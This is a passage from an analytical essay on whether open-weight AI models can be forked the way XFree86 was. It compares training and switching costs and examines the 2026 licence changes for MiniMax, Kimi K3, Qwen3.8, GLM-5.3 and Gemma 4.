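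Distributors could share the work because programmers can work on separate parts of a program at the same time. One person can fix a graphics driver while another fixes the keyboard code, and a maintainer can combine the two patches in minutes if they touch different files. The next release contains both, along with every earlier fix. Anyone with the source can rebuild the program on an ordinary computer to test a change. Ten companies that each contribute one programmer get roughly ten programmers' work, minus the time they spend reviewing and coordinating.

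### Why weights are harder to share

When two groups fine-tune the same model, one for law and one for programming, they change many of the same weights, so nobody can apply both sets of changes like patches to code. Averaging the two sets of weights sometimes gives a model that is fairly good at both tasks, but the result is hard to predict.

Large developers face this problem too, and solve it with more training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's newest models, describes how the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them. The single model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token, or word fragment, towards those of the specialist. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean developer combined twelve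 specialists in a similar way. Separate groups could in principle each train some of the specialists, but they would need to start from the same base model, and somebody would have to pay for the final training run.

Specialists also can't supply everything that a new generation adds, because much of the improvement comes from the base model. The Solar developers owned the previous version and had good reason to reuse it, yet only about 2.3% of the new model's parameters started from old values. They discarded the rest of the old weights when they changed the design. Moonshot's Kimi K3 likewise changed how the model's layers pass information to one another and how most of them compare distant parts of a text. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that Moonshot had already published both techniques. Outsiders can use them in a new training run, but they can't simply add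 them to the existing weights of Kimi K2.

The original data are usually missing as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A fork's developers would have to assemble trillions of tokens themselves, and further training on a different mixture of text could make the model lose skills it already has.

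Finally, volunteers can't contribute to a large training run an evening at a time. DeepSeek trained V3, its previous-generation model, on 2,048 linked GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), which would have taken about eight weeks. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train its largest Llama 3 model, and the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. A fork's developers would need to rent such a cluster and employ people who can keep it running.

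### What training costs

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compiled training figures from developers' reports for governments considering a model of their own. Training is usually measured in GPU hours, and one GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. A price of $2 per GPU hour is reasonable for 2026. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) assumed this price because it was close to the median for the GPU its researchers rented.

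*EngGPT2* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a smaller model, which used about a sixtieth of the computation of DeepSeek V3. The project took about 250,000 GPU hours and cost an estimated €500,000. Training the base model took 235,000 of those hours, and the final stages, which teach the model to follow instructions, took 4,000.

| Training run | What the developers did | GPU hours | Cost |
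|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Trained a new model | About 6 million | About $12 million at $2 an hour |
| DeepSeek V3 | Trained a new model | 2.788 million | $5.576 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Trained a new model | About 1.376 million | About $2.75 million |
| EngGPT2 | Trained a new model | About 250,000 | About €500,000 |
| MiniMax-M1, last stage | Applied reinforcement learning to existing weights | About 258,000 | $0.53 million |
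| Llama-Nemotron, last stage | Applied reinforcement learning to a model based on Llama 3 | 140,000 | $0.28 million at $2 an hour |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 70B | Trained Llama on 200 billion more tokens and on instructions | About 76,000 | $0.15 million at $2 an hour |

Further training can take far less computation than the original training. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to South-East Asian languages with about 1% of the 6.4 million GPU hours that Meta used to train a Llama 3 model of that size.

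But the low figures often cover only part of the work. MiniMax's $0.53 million paid for three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. The company had already trained the same weights on another 7.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter (large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token). By that rule, the extra tokens took about 63% as much computation as all of DeepSeek V3's training, which would have cost some $3.5 million at DeepSeek's prices.

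DeepSeek has published the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and its 33 trillion training tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its main training run needed about three times as much computation as V3's. At V3's efficiency and $2 an hour, that would take 8.2 million GPU hours and cost $16.5 million, though newer hardware may have made it cheaper. Lu and colleagues warn that published costs often cover only the final run and leave out other development costs, such as failed experiments, data preparation and salaries.

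A fork doesn't have to match a new generation straight away. DeepSeek spent about a year updating V3 from the same weights, ending with V3.2 in December 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took 4.2 septillion operations in total, compared with 3.3 septillion for V3. The difference would cost about $1.5 million at V3's prices. Over the same period, the model's score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 13 points, from 133 to 146. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is 8 points. This is strong evidence that old weights can be improved a good deal at a modest cost. DeepSeek's staff had the original data and knew how they had trained the model, so outsiders would probably have spent more and gained less. Outsiders would also still have faced a much larger bill to match V4 when it came out.

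### How frozen copies age

Old software gets worse in absolute terms as attackers find security holes in it and new hardware comes out that it doesn't support. XFree86 4.3, for example, didn't support newer graphics cards.

A weights file doesn't decay in this way. Given the same input and settings, a model from 2024 performs as well in 2026 as it did at release. But the software around it changes. The November 2026 release of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, began phasing out an older programming interface, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Anyone who built a product on that interface will eventually have to edit its code, though not the weights. The model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data, but a company can partly compensate by supplying current documents with each question.

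Most of the cost of freezing therefore comes from missing newer models, which come out much more often than new X servers did. XFree86 4.4 came out a year after 4.3. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-4.6, 4.7, 5 and 5.1 between September 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of 51 to 83 days. By April, a company that froze on GLM-4.7 in December had a model that scored 5 points below GLM-5.1 on Epoch's index, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

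Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones show how quickly the field moves. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. An earlier Epoch study found a gap of three months for 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete, and DeepSeek put its own V4-Pro three to six months behind on reasoning. Hugging Face estimates two to five months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

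The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading laboratories keep some of their best models unreleased. These figures are for the newest open model on each date. A company that kept using the best open model from January 2026 started about four months behind the best closed one and would be about sixteen months behind by January 2027.

Staying on an old release can also be expensive. With an input of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 does and 10% of the memory for keeping track of the text. A host that stays on V3.2 therefore pays more to process very long documents, and a competitor on V4-Pro can charge less. The difference is smaller for short inputs.

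An old model is good enough for many users anyway. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from July 2024, was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152 million downloads since its release. Some of these downloads are automated, and older models have had longer to accumulate them. Still, a company that uses a small model to sort emails may gain nothing from a newer one. For that company *B* is close to zero, and it has no reason to pay for a fork.

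### Switching between models

In 2004 distributors had no replacement for XFree86 to switch to, even though X servers shared a common interface, the X protocol. A common interface is therefore not enough to make software easy to replace, though people sometimes give it as the reason AI models are.

Model users have several choices at any time. K2.5, K2.6, GLM-5.2 and K3 each led the open models on a widely used index at some point in 2026. Three days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model of similar size. Customers who don't need to hold the weights can also choose a closed model, though often at a much higher price. 凤凰网 reports prices per million output tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2.

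Users can switch models very quickly. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models, so its customers can often change models by editing a name. Among the open models on OpenRouter, Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi's share rose from zero to 27.2% by January 2026 with a model released only in December. The data cover just the ten most-used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Meta model made the list. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service built for switching, so they probably move faster than a bank with a model on its own servers. Meta's decline followed the disappointing launch of Llama 4, so it shows how easily users can leave, but not that a licence made them do so.

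What still ties users down is mostly their own work:

- Fine-tuning applies only to the weights it started from. A company that kept its training examples can repeat the process on a new model, often at little cost, but one that lost them has to collect new ones.
- Prompts that work well with one model may produce longer, vaguer or wrongly formatted answers from another.
- A company in medicine or finance may have spent months testing a model's errors before it could use the model at all, and would have to repeat those tests.
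- Hardware may not suit the new model. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes the engineering that an older type of AMD accelerator needs to run this smaller V4 model. DeepSeek stores most of the model's weights in a four-bit format, which the accelerator has to unpack as it runs.

Switching to a larger model can also require more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which draws on Moonshot's technical paper. Even at four bits each, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. The AMD server in the DeepSeek study has about half a terabyte of accelerator memory, so its owner could not switch to K3 without buying or renting more machines.

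Upgrading to a steward's new release often takes the same work as switching to a rival. A company that upgrades from K2.6 to K3 has to test its prompts, repeat its fine-tuning and find more memory. *W* should therefore include only the extra work of switching to a rival instead of upgrading, which may be quite small.

### A model host in 2026

Suppose a company makes $5 million a year in revenue, and $2 million in gross profit, by selling access to an open-weight model. The next version has a commercial restriction that requires hosts to pay the steward 10% of their revenue from it. Accepting these terms would cost the company $500,000 a year.

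To switch, the company assigns two engineers for three months, at $300,000 a year each, and repeats its fine-tuning with 4,000 GPU hours, as many as EngGPT2's final stages took. The total is about $160,000, which overstates *W* because it includes work an upgrade would also have required. If the company freezes instead and half its customers leave for hosts with newer models, it loses $1 million in profit.

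Suppose that ten hosts split the cost of a fork equally and together employ ten researchers at $400,000 each. Keeping up with the steward's minor updates adds $1.5 million of computing, the estimate for DeepSeek's improvements to V3, so each host pays $550,000 a year. In a year when the steward releases a new generation, a run like V4-Pro's raises each host's share to $2.05 million.

| Extra cost in the first year | Linux distributor, 2004 | Model host, 2026 |
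|---|---|---|
| Share of a fork | $50,000 | $550,000, or $2.05 million to match a new generation |
| Accept | $75,000, plus any objection on principle | $500,000 |
| Switch | $4.5 million | $160,000 |
| Fall behind | $1 million | $1 million |

The host switches, and this result doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions. Switching would still be the cheapest option if the engineering work cost three times as much.

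If there were no rival model, the choice would be much closer. With ten backers, accepting the new terms would cost slightly less than maintaining a fork that keeps up with minor updates. With twenty, the fork would cost each host $275,000, much less than accepting, at least until the next generation. A fork of weights is therefore most likely when several leading developers tighten their terms at about the same time, because that would raise *W* for everyone.

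Ten hosts could also fork much more cheaply by splitting the cost of one round of reinforcement learning like MiniMax's, at $53,000 each plus staff. But if that won back only half of the lost customers, each host would still be $500,000 worse off than with the steward's new model.

### Firms and laboratories that continue anyway

Well-funded organisations build on other people's weights, which is the best evidence that an old release isn't a dead end. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's summer report, says that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released from January to July 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones.

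Public money can pay for this work too. Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, and further training of a 70-billion-parameter model costs $150,000, which many universities could afford. A public laboratory can also end the dependence on a steward by training a model from scratch, as a Swiss public consortium did with Apertus. The consortium published the weights, data and training code, so anyone who continues from Apertus has something much closer to the complete source that X.Org's developers had.

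So a determined group could fork a model under a permissive licence, and a government or large company could pay for a fork by itself. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivative models, but very few derivatives are forks. Most derivatives serve a narrower purpose than the original and do not try to replace it. Many of the American adaptations, for example, only compress a model, change its file format or make it run on particular chips.

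Private continuation isn't a community fork either. Cursor sells Composer 2 inside its own product and has not released the weights, so other Kimi users can't adopt the model, improve it or share its cost. If Moonshot tightened its terms, Composer 2 would protect only Cursor. A comparable firm in 2004 would have maintained a private copy of XFree86 for its own customers, and everyone else would still have had to choose between the new licence and the old code.

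SEA-LION comes closer, because it publishes its weights. But AI Singapore did not set out to replace Llama, and it has built versions on both Llama and Google's Gemma. An organisation that can pay for further training has little reason to stay with one model family. Each time, it can start from the best weights available on acceptable terms, which will usually be a rival's latest release rather than an old one from the developer that changed its licence. Volunteers have done more with image models, which are generally much smaller.

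## Language models whose licences changed in 2026

Between April and August 2026, four Chinese developers (MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai) put new commercial conditions on open-weight language models, while Google loosened its licence terms with Gemma 4. Most of the new conditions apply to hosts, which run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Hosts choose model versions for their customers, much as Linux distributors chose an X server for their users, so a refusal like the distributors' refusal in 2004 would be easiest to see among hosts.

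| Release | Earlier terms | New terms | Who needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, April | M2.5: commercial use with attribution | Commercial use only by written authorisation | Every commercial user |
| MiniMax M3, June | M2.7's terms | Small businesses send a notice, larger ones ask | Products with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Kimi K3, July | K2.6: MIT plus a credit clause | Large hosts sign an agreement | Hosts whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
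| Qwen3.8-Max, August | None: earlier Max models were closed | Large hosts and makers of work assistants need a licence | Those businesses, if group revenue exceeds $50 million in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August | Apache 2.0 for the related Qwen3.8-27B | The same two businesses need a licence | Those businesses, at any size |
| GLM-5.3, August | GLM-5.2: MIT | The largest hosts pass a security review | Hosts whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in 12 months |
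| Gemma 4 | Google's custom terms, with use restrictions | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |

### MiniMax M2.7 and the protests

MiniMax had used several licences before M2.7. An early one required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request separate permission. M2, released in October 2025, initially carried a plain MIT label, and ModelCloud also listed MIT as the licence for its converted copy.

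M2.5 followed in February 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models, described its licence as a modified MIT licence that required attribution for commercial use. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) noted that it was not an approved open-source licence. MiniMax also kept a second, stricter licence in M2.5's GitHub repository, which prohibited nine uses, such as supporting any military purpose. Neither licence required a business to ask permission first. Fireworks sold access to M2.5, and Nvidia's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* describes the model as ready for commercial use.

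MiniMax released M2.7 on 11 April. The model's licence defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", and bans it without prior written authorisation. The definition expressly covers hosted access, fine-tuned versions and paid products that rely on the model. It has no revenue threshold, so a freelancer needs the same permission as a cloud provider.

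Users protested on the Hugging Face page for MiniMax's model, where three threads about the licence had 56, 16 and 10 comments by August. Those counts slightly overstate the anger, because in the longest thread several people told the critics to be grateful for a free model that had cost millions to make, and another person was seeking a refund for a subscription.

The person who started that thread objected to MiniMax calling this model open source, but not to proprietary models in general. Others disliked the label "Modified-MIT", which suggested a permissive licence with a small change.

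Others worried about what they could do with the model's output. One asked whether he needed permission to write a commercial application with M2.7, which the licence does not clearly answer. Another argued that if a hobbyist used M2.7 to fix a Linux graphics driver, every company running Linux would then have "illegal code" on its machines. That claim goes well beyond the licence, which restricts use of the model and its derivatives but does not mention code the model writes. A hobbyist's fix is also unlikely to count as "primarily intended" to make money.

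The same user raised the GPL, as Cannon had for XFree86. The milder licence that some people had found in the repository from six hours before release banned military use. He thought this ban conflicted with the GPL, which would make M2.7 useless for contributing to most free software. But a patch written with a model does not normally contain a copy of the model, so the GPL's rule against further restrictions would matter only if the model's licence also restricted its output.

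Ryan Lee, who runs developer relations at MiniMax, replied in the thread that hosts had been selling poor versions of the company's models under its name, and that customers blamed MiniMax. He said some hosts had compressed the weights too far or used the wrong prompt template, and others had quietly substituted a different model. Lee agreed that "modified MIT" was a bad description and removed it. He said personal use was free and companies would not necessarily have to pay, but MiniMax wanted them to get in touch.

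Users replied that MiniMax could deal with bad hosts by letting only those that met a quality standard use its trademark. They also pointed out that a comment from one employee did not change the licence. This objection was fair, because Lee had written that personal use came with "no strings attached", while the licence prohibited five activities for everyone.

Lee also said that some of his colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and warned that a mass backlash would help them argue against the next release. A model developer can stop publishing weights and still sell access to its models, so protesters who want better terms risk getting no weights at all. XFree86's critics had less reason to fear that the project would stop releasing its code, because it had no hosted product to rely on instead.

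One participant on Nvidia's developer forum proposed a fork in the thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, suggesting that people work out how MiniMax had made M2.7 and apply the same improvements to M2.5. The idea came from MiniMax's statement that M2.7 had helped to improve itself. According to MiniMax, an internal version had spent more than 100 rounds rewriting a programming scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and improved its performance by 30%. Outsiders could copy that part fairly cheaply because it requires no change to the weights. The rest of the improvement came from training, which nobody in the thread offered to pay for.

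### MiniMax M3 and the download figures

MiniMax relaxed its terms about two months later with its M3 licence. A business whose products using M3 earn up to $20 million a year only has to display the credit and send one email. Above that, it needs written authorisation. Only revenue from those products counts, so a very large company can try the model in a small product without seeking authorisation.

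The new licence has a drafting problem. Its opening sentence still grants permission only "for non-commercial purposes", so commercial users have to infer permission from the conditions that follow. This may be why Nvidia's *MiniMax-M3* describes the model as ready for non-commercial use.

Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) reports that the mood improved after M3. One user thanked the team for listening to feedback on M2.7, although some developers still found the definition of commercial use vague. Another user called the new licence "great" and asked Lee to apply it to M2.7 so he could use that model professionally. The old terms had apparently kept him from doing so, which is rare direct evidence of a licence affecting a user.

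Lee had asked the protesters which clauses blocked legitimate uses, so their answers probably influenced M3's terms. MiniMax may also have decided that corresponding with every small business was not worth the effort. Either way, it conceded much sooner than Elastic or Redis, and without a rival fork.

Hugging Face reports how often people and programs downloaded each model in the previous month. The counts below come from its pages for MiniMax's M2.5, M2.7 and M3.

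| Model | Commercial terms | Downloads in the previous month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2.5 | Attribution | 605,261 | 26 August 2026 |
| M2.7 | Written authorisation | 908,553 | 22 August 2026 |
| M3 | Notice, or authorisation above $20 million | 189,018 | 21 July 2026 |

M2.7 had 50% more downloads than M2.5, so most users probably did not refuse M2.7 and stay on M2.5. M2.5's total is still high for a model that was six months old and had two successors, and some of it may come from companies avoiding the new licence. But downloads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also stayed high long after newer models came out. Without a count of M2.5's downloads from before April, nobody can tell how much of its later use was a response to the licence.

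M3 is a slightly better test, because anyone who disliked M2.7's licence had a reason to move to it. M3's download count in July was only about a fifth of M2.7's in August, but M3 was just a few weeks old and many people downloaded it in other forms. A compressed version from Nvidia had 183,048 downloads in a month, and Hugging Face listed 58 compressed versions. M3 also has a new design that handles images and video, so software set up for M2.7 might not run it.

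M2.7 was evidently widely used despite its strict licence. Many of its users could have been private individuals, whom MiniMax allowed to use it freely. The count does not show which businesses had permission and which never asked for it. At least one established host, Ollama, obtained a commercial licence. Nvidia offered a trial of M2.7 from the day of release, and Nvidia's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives the licence as "Modified MIT", the name that Lee withdrew. A customer who relied on that page could easily have broken the real terms unknowingly.

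Model size also affected people's choices. One critic of the licence wrote that many owners of machines with 200 to 400 gigabytes of graphics memory liked MiniMax because few other models of that size were as good. He wanted to keep using it but said he might have to look elsewhere "just to be sure". Someone with a larger machine could have moved to Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which came out in the same month under the MIT licence.

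### Kimi K3

Moonshot's licence for the Kimi K2 models required only a credit from very large users. ScanCode LicenseDB lists that licence as permissive, under the name *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July under a licence with a new condition for hosts.

Moonshot AI's K3 licence defines hosting, which it calls "Model as a Service", as giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that leaves them in meaningful control of the inputs, parameters or training data. Companies that sell finished products containing K3, or that only pass requests to somebody else's server, are not hosts. A host must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt.

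The threshold counts the whole group's revenue, however little of it comes from Kimi. According to Huxiu, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access needs no agreement, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one before it sells K3 to its first customer.

Observers disagree about how many hosts the clause covers. The blog Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low" and suggested that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeded it. Huxiu reported that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access in China, had total revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Both can be right, since the American market has many more large hosts. In China the clause mostly affects the cloud divisions of big companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

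Hosts offered K3 despite its new licence. Seven providers had it on OpenRouter the day its weights were released, Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Novita's *Kimi K3* lists the same prices. Nvidia (2026) added a trial service on 20 August, again with the old "Modified MIT" label.

That number is decent evidence that hosts accepted the terms. Serving a model with a 1.56-terabyte weights file takes preparation, so at least some of the seven had probably worked with Moonshot beforehand. But the number does not prove that each had signed an agreement, since a provider might have been below the threshold or gone ahead without one. The identical prices could reflect a revenue-sharing deal that left little room for discounts, or a model so expensive to run that nobody could afford to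 undercut its developer.

Moonshot avoided one of MiniMax's mistakes by consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source. Willison, who dislikes Moonshot's custom licences, gave the company credit for this.

### Talks about sharing revenue

Moonshot asks hosts for a share of what they earn from its models. Chinasoft International, a software company listed in Hong Kong, disclosed such an agreement on 20 July without giving the percentage. Paddy Srinivasan, the chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed another to Reuters. Huxiu relays both reports and adds that, according to a Reuters source, Moonshot had asked some partners for up to 30%. On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in separate talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their clouds for up to 30% of the related revenue. The talks were at an early stage, and none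 of the companies had confirmed any terms.

A host that earned $5 million a year from K3 would owe Moonshot up to $1.5 million, about nine times the invented estimate of $160,000 for moving a similar business to a different model. But hosts usually sell many models and can offer K3 to customers who ask for it and DeepSeek's models to everyone else. The fee applies only to K3 income, so paying it may still be worthwhile if K3 brings in customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor, but not if they would have used another of the host's models.

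Hosts also benefit from such deals. Srinivasan said that DigitalOcean's included help running the models efficiently and early access to the next generation. Neither a frozen copy nor a fork can provide early access, and a host that ignored the licence would be unlikely to get it.

A contract also exposes American hosts to political risk. The US government was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models when K3 came out. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks the government might struggle to stop a company from downloading published weights, because the law could treat the download as an exempt transfer of information. A paid agreement with Moonshot is much easier to regulate. The Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and sanctions on Moonshot would make the contract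 unlawful. A host that stayed on K2.6 or switched to a model under MIT terms would avoid this risk as well as the fee.

Moonshot had its own reasons to let other companies host K3. It had so little spare computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups after the model's launch, and some customers refused to send data to a Chinese company's servers. Without other hosts, Moonshot would have lost many of these sales, so both sides had a reason to reach an agreement.

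Some of the press missed the change. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reported the bank's forecast that Chinese developers might charge cloud providers for "paid weights", and said that K3 came under open-source terms. The article appeared on 28 July, the day after Moonshot published a licence that already provided for such charges. How much money the charges will bring in is uncertain. Huxiu concluded in late August that the new licences had so far given developers a chance to negotiate, but no significant revenue.

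### Qwen3.8-Max and Flash-Next

In August Alibaba released weights from Max, its largest class of model, for the first time. Its Qwen team calls the downloadable version Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. This version handles only text, while the Max service that Alibaba sells also accepts images. Max had been a closed product before the new licence, so users had no older open version to keep using or fork.

According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the model's licence resembles MIT but has two additions. The first is a credit clause with the same thresholds as Kimi's. The second requires hosts and makers of coding assistants to get a separate licence if their annual revenue exceeds $50 million. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes the coding-assistant group as makers of an "AI work assistant" and reports that the $50 million threshold covers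 aggregate revenue over any 12 months. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has no such limits.

Two weeks later, on 26 August, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of the design for its next generation of models. The model's licence, Qwen's Community License 1.0, has no revenue threshold for either business, so anyone who sells access to the model needs a licence from Alibaba, however little they earn. Internal use is free, as with K3.

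The licence defines an AI work assistant as an independent product designed mainly for coding or office work, and names Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features within other kinds of product do not count. Huxiu reads the Max version of this clause as an attempt to stop others from using Alibaba's best weights for free to compete with Qoder. An editor like Cursor would probably need Alibaba's permission. Under K3's licence, the same product would probably not count as a host and would only have to credit Moonshot.

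Users responded to Flash-Next by opening two discussion threads, one to ask why it wasn't under Apache 2.0 and the other titled "Custom license?" with a sad face. The new terms could affect even small hosts, because Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters and needs far less hardware than Max.

Adoption of Max was low at first. Qwen's page showed 3,832 downloads within days of release. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) gives a total of 38,800 by about 1 September. That article appears to be machine-written, but its figure for another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, agrees with an independent count.

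The licence is only one possible reason for the slow start. At 2.4 trillion parameters, the model is far too big for most companies to run. Reviewers also disagree about its quality. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* ranks it second to K3 among open models in overall intelligence, but in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought it performed worse than other models of its size.

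### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 and several earlier models under the MIT licence. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026 with one added condition, which Brand and Lambert quote in full. If a host and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, the host must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model for any commercial purpose. Z.ai decides what the review involves, within reason.

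At most a few dozen companies in the world have that much revenue and also sell access to AI models, and probably fewer. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, concludes that the licence works like MIT for everyone else. Brand and Lambert were more worried, because the English text does not define "affiliates". A small host partly owned by a huge company might not know whether it counts as one. The Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines.

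The condition looks like a commercial restriction because it depends on revenue, but Z.ai had a security reason for caution. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had delayed releasing the weights because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This does not fully explain the threshold, since a careless host with $1 billion in revenue could also give criminals access, and anyone can download the weights. Reviewing only the biggest hosts would reach the most customers for the least work and would also give Z.ai some leverage over companies that sell its model.

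MiniMax also imposed a restriction for reasons other than fees, excluding users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from its video model H3. Lee attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit from Hollywood studios, and the company cited changing regulation for the rest.

A single early count of GLM-5.3's downloads is weak evidence that users preferred a more permissive licence. On 2 September, noze found 94,403 downloads for GLM-5.3 and 441,348 for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released under the MIT licence at about the same time. Four days later, Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads for the main model. Flash is also less than half the size of the main model, so more people can run it.

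### Developers who kept MIT terms

DeepSeek is the best available comparison because it changed its prices but not its licence. On 13 August it released a new version of V4-Pro under the standard MIT licence and raised its own prices. The peak price for a million output tokens went from 6 yuan to 27, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek gives away the weights and tries to earn money by running them better than others can. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said third parties could not match the company's costs. After the price rise, third parties could charge more than before and still undercut DeepSeek.

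Z.ai used a similar approach before GLM-5.3. It raised prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and calls to its service still grew by 400%. Most of its 2025 revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. A developer can therefore make money from MIT-licensed weights, though Z.ai's growth may have come more from rising demand for AI than from the licence.

V4-Pro gave hosts and their customers a realistic alternative to K3. In Z.ai's comparison, V4-Pro's August version scored 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against K3's 88.3. K3 had a larger lead on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at 67.5 to 62.7. At peak times DeepSeek charged about $4 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, roughly a quarter of K3's price. Price alone could explain any move by customers from K3 to V4-Pro.

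Park compares K3 with DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, which is under the MIT licence, and suggests that the custom licence limited K3's adoption. By about 1 September, V4-Flash had 4.65 million downloads and K3 had 2.78 million. But K3 is about nine times larger, and its count is high for a file that few organisations can use. If every download had been a complete copy, Hugging Face would have sent more than four exabytes (four million terabytes) in five weeks. Most of the downloads were probably partial or automated requests, so the figures are weak evidence of either licence's effect.

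A better comparison would follow the same hosts' sales of K2.6, K3 and V4-Pro for several months before and after July, but hosts have not published such figures. V4-Pro still matters for the prediction drawn from XFree86, because hosts could offer it without signing anything, and so could refuse Moonshot's terms without doing any development work.

### Gemma 4 and other licences that became looser

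Google released Gemma 3 under its own custom terms, which included a revisable use policy and imposed duties on derivatives. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Brand and Lambert report that Meta has also switched to Apache 2.0, at the same time as the leading Chinese developers have moved to more restrictive licences.

A participant in the MiniMax protests wrote that Gemma 3 was a great model with a terrible licence, that it had attracted much less attention than it deserved, and that Google had changed the licence for this reason. He predicted that MiniMax would learn the same lesson. This is one user's account of Google's motives. Competition explains the change equally well, because by 2025 many of Gemma's rivals already carried MIT or Apache licences.

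Higher downloads for Gemma 4 would not prove that its freer licence attracted users, because it is also a newer model. Use by the companies whose lawyers had rejected Gemma 3 would be stronger evidence. The change gives people who disliked the old terms a reason to upgrade, since those terms still apply to Gemma 3. A tighter licence gives users a reason to stay with the older version.

Several of the companies now adding conditions had loosened earlier restrictions. For its first Qwen models in 2023, Alibaba required anyone with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for a licence, but it released many later ones under Apache 2.0. Z.ai limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research, then allowed companies to use the next two after registering, and adopted MIT with GLM-4.5. DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3, then released its reasoning model R1 under MIT. Brand and Lambert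 say that decision led many other Chinese developers to use MIT or Apache licences in 2025.

Bargaining power explains much of this pattern. A developer has to offer better terms when it needs users than when its model is already in demand. Moonshot tightened its licence when K3 was the best open model available. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, since V4-Pro was nearly as good and stayed under MIT. DeepSeek's lower costs may let it earn enough from its own service without a stricter licence.

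Whatever the cause, these reversals happened without forks. Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax all relaxed their terms while users could choose other developers' models.

### Whether anyone forked a relicensed model

No community fork of MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.2 appears in the threads, model pages or press coverage of these licence changes. A small fork may have gone unnoticed, but one that drew users away from the original, as X.Org and Valkey did, would have been hard to miss.

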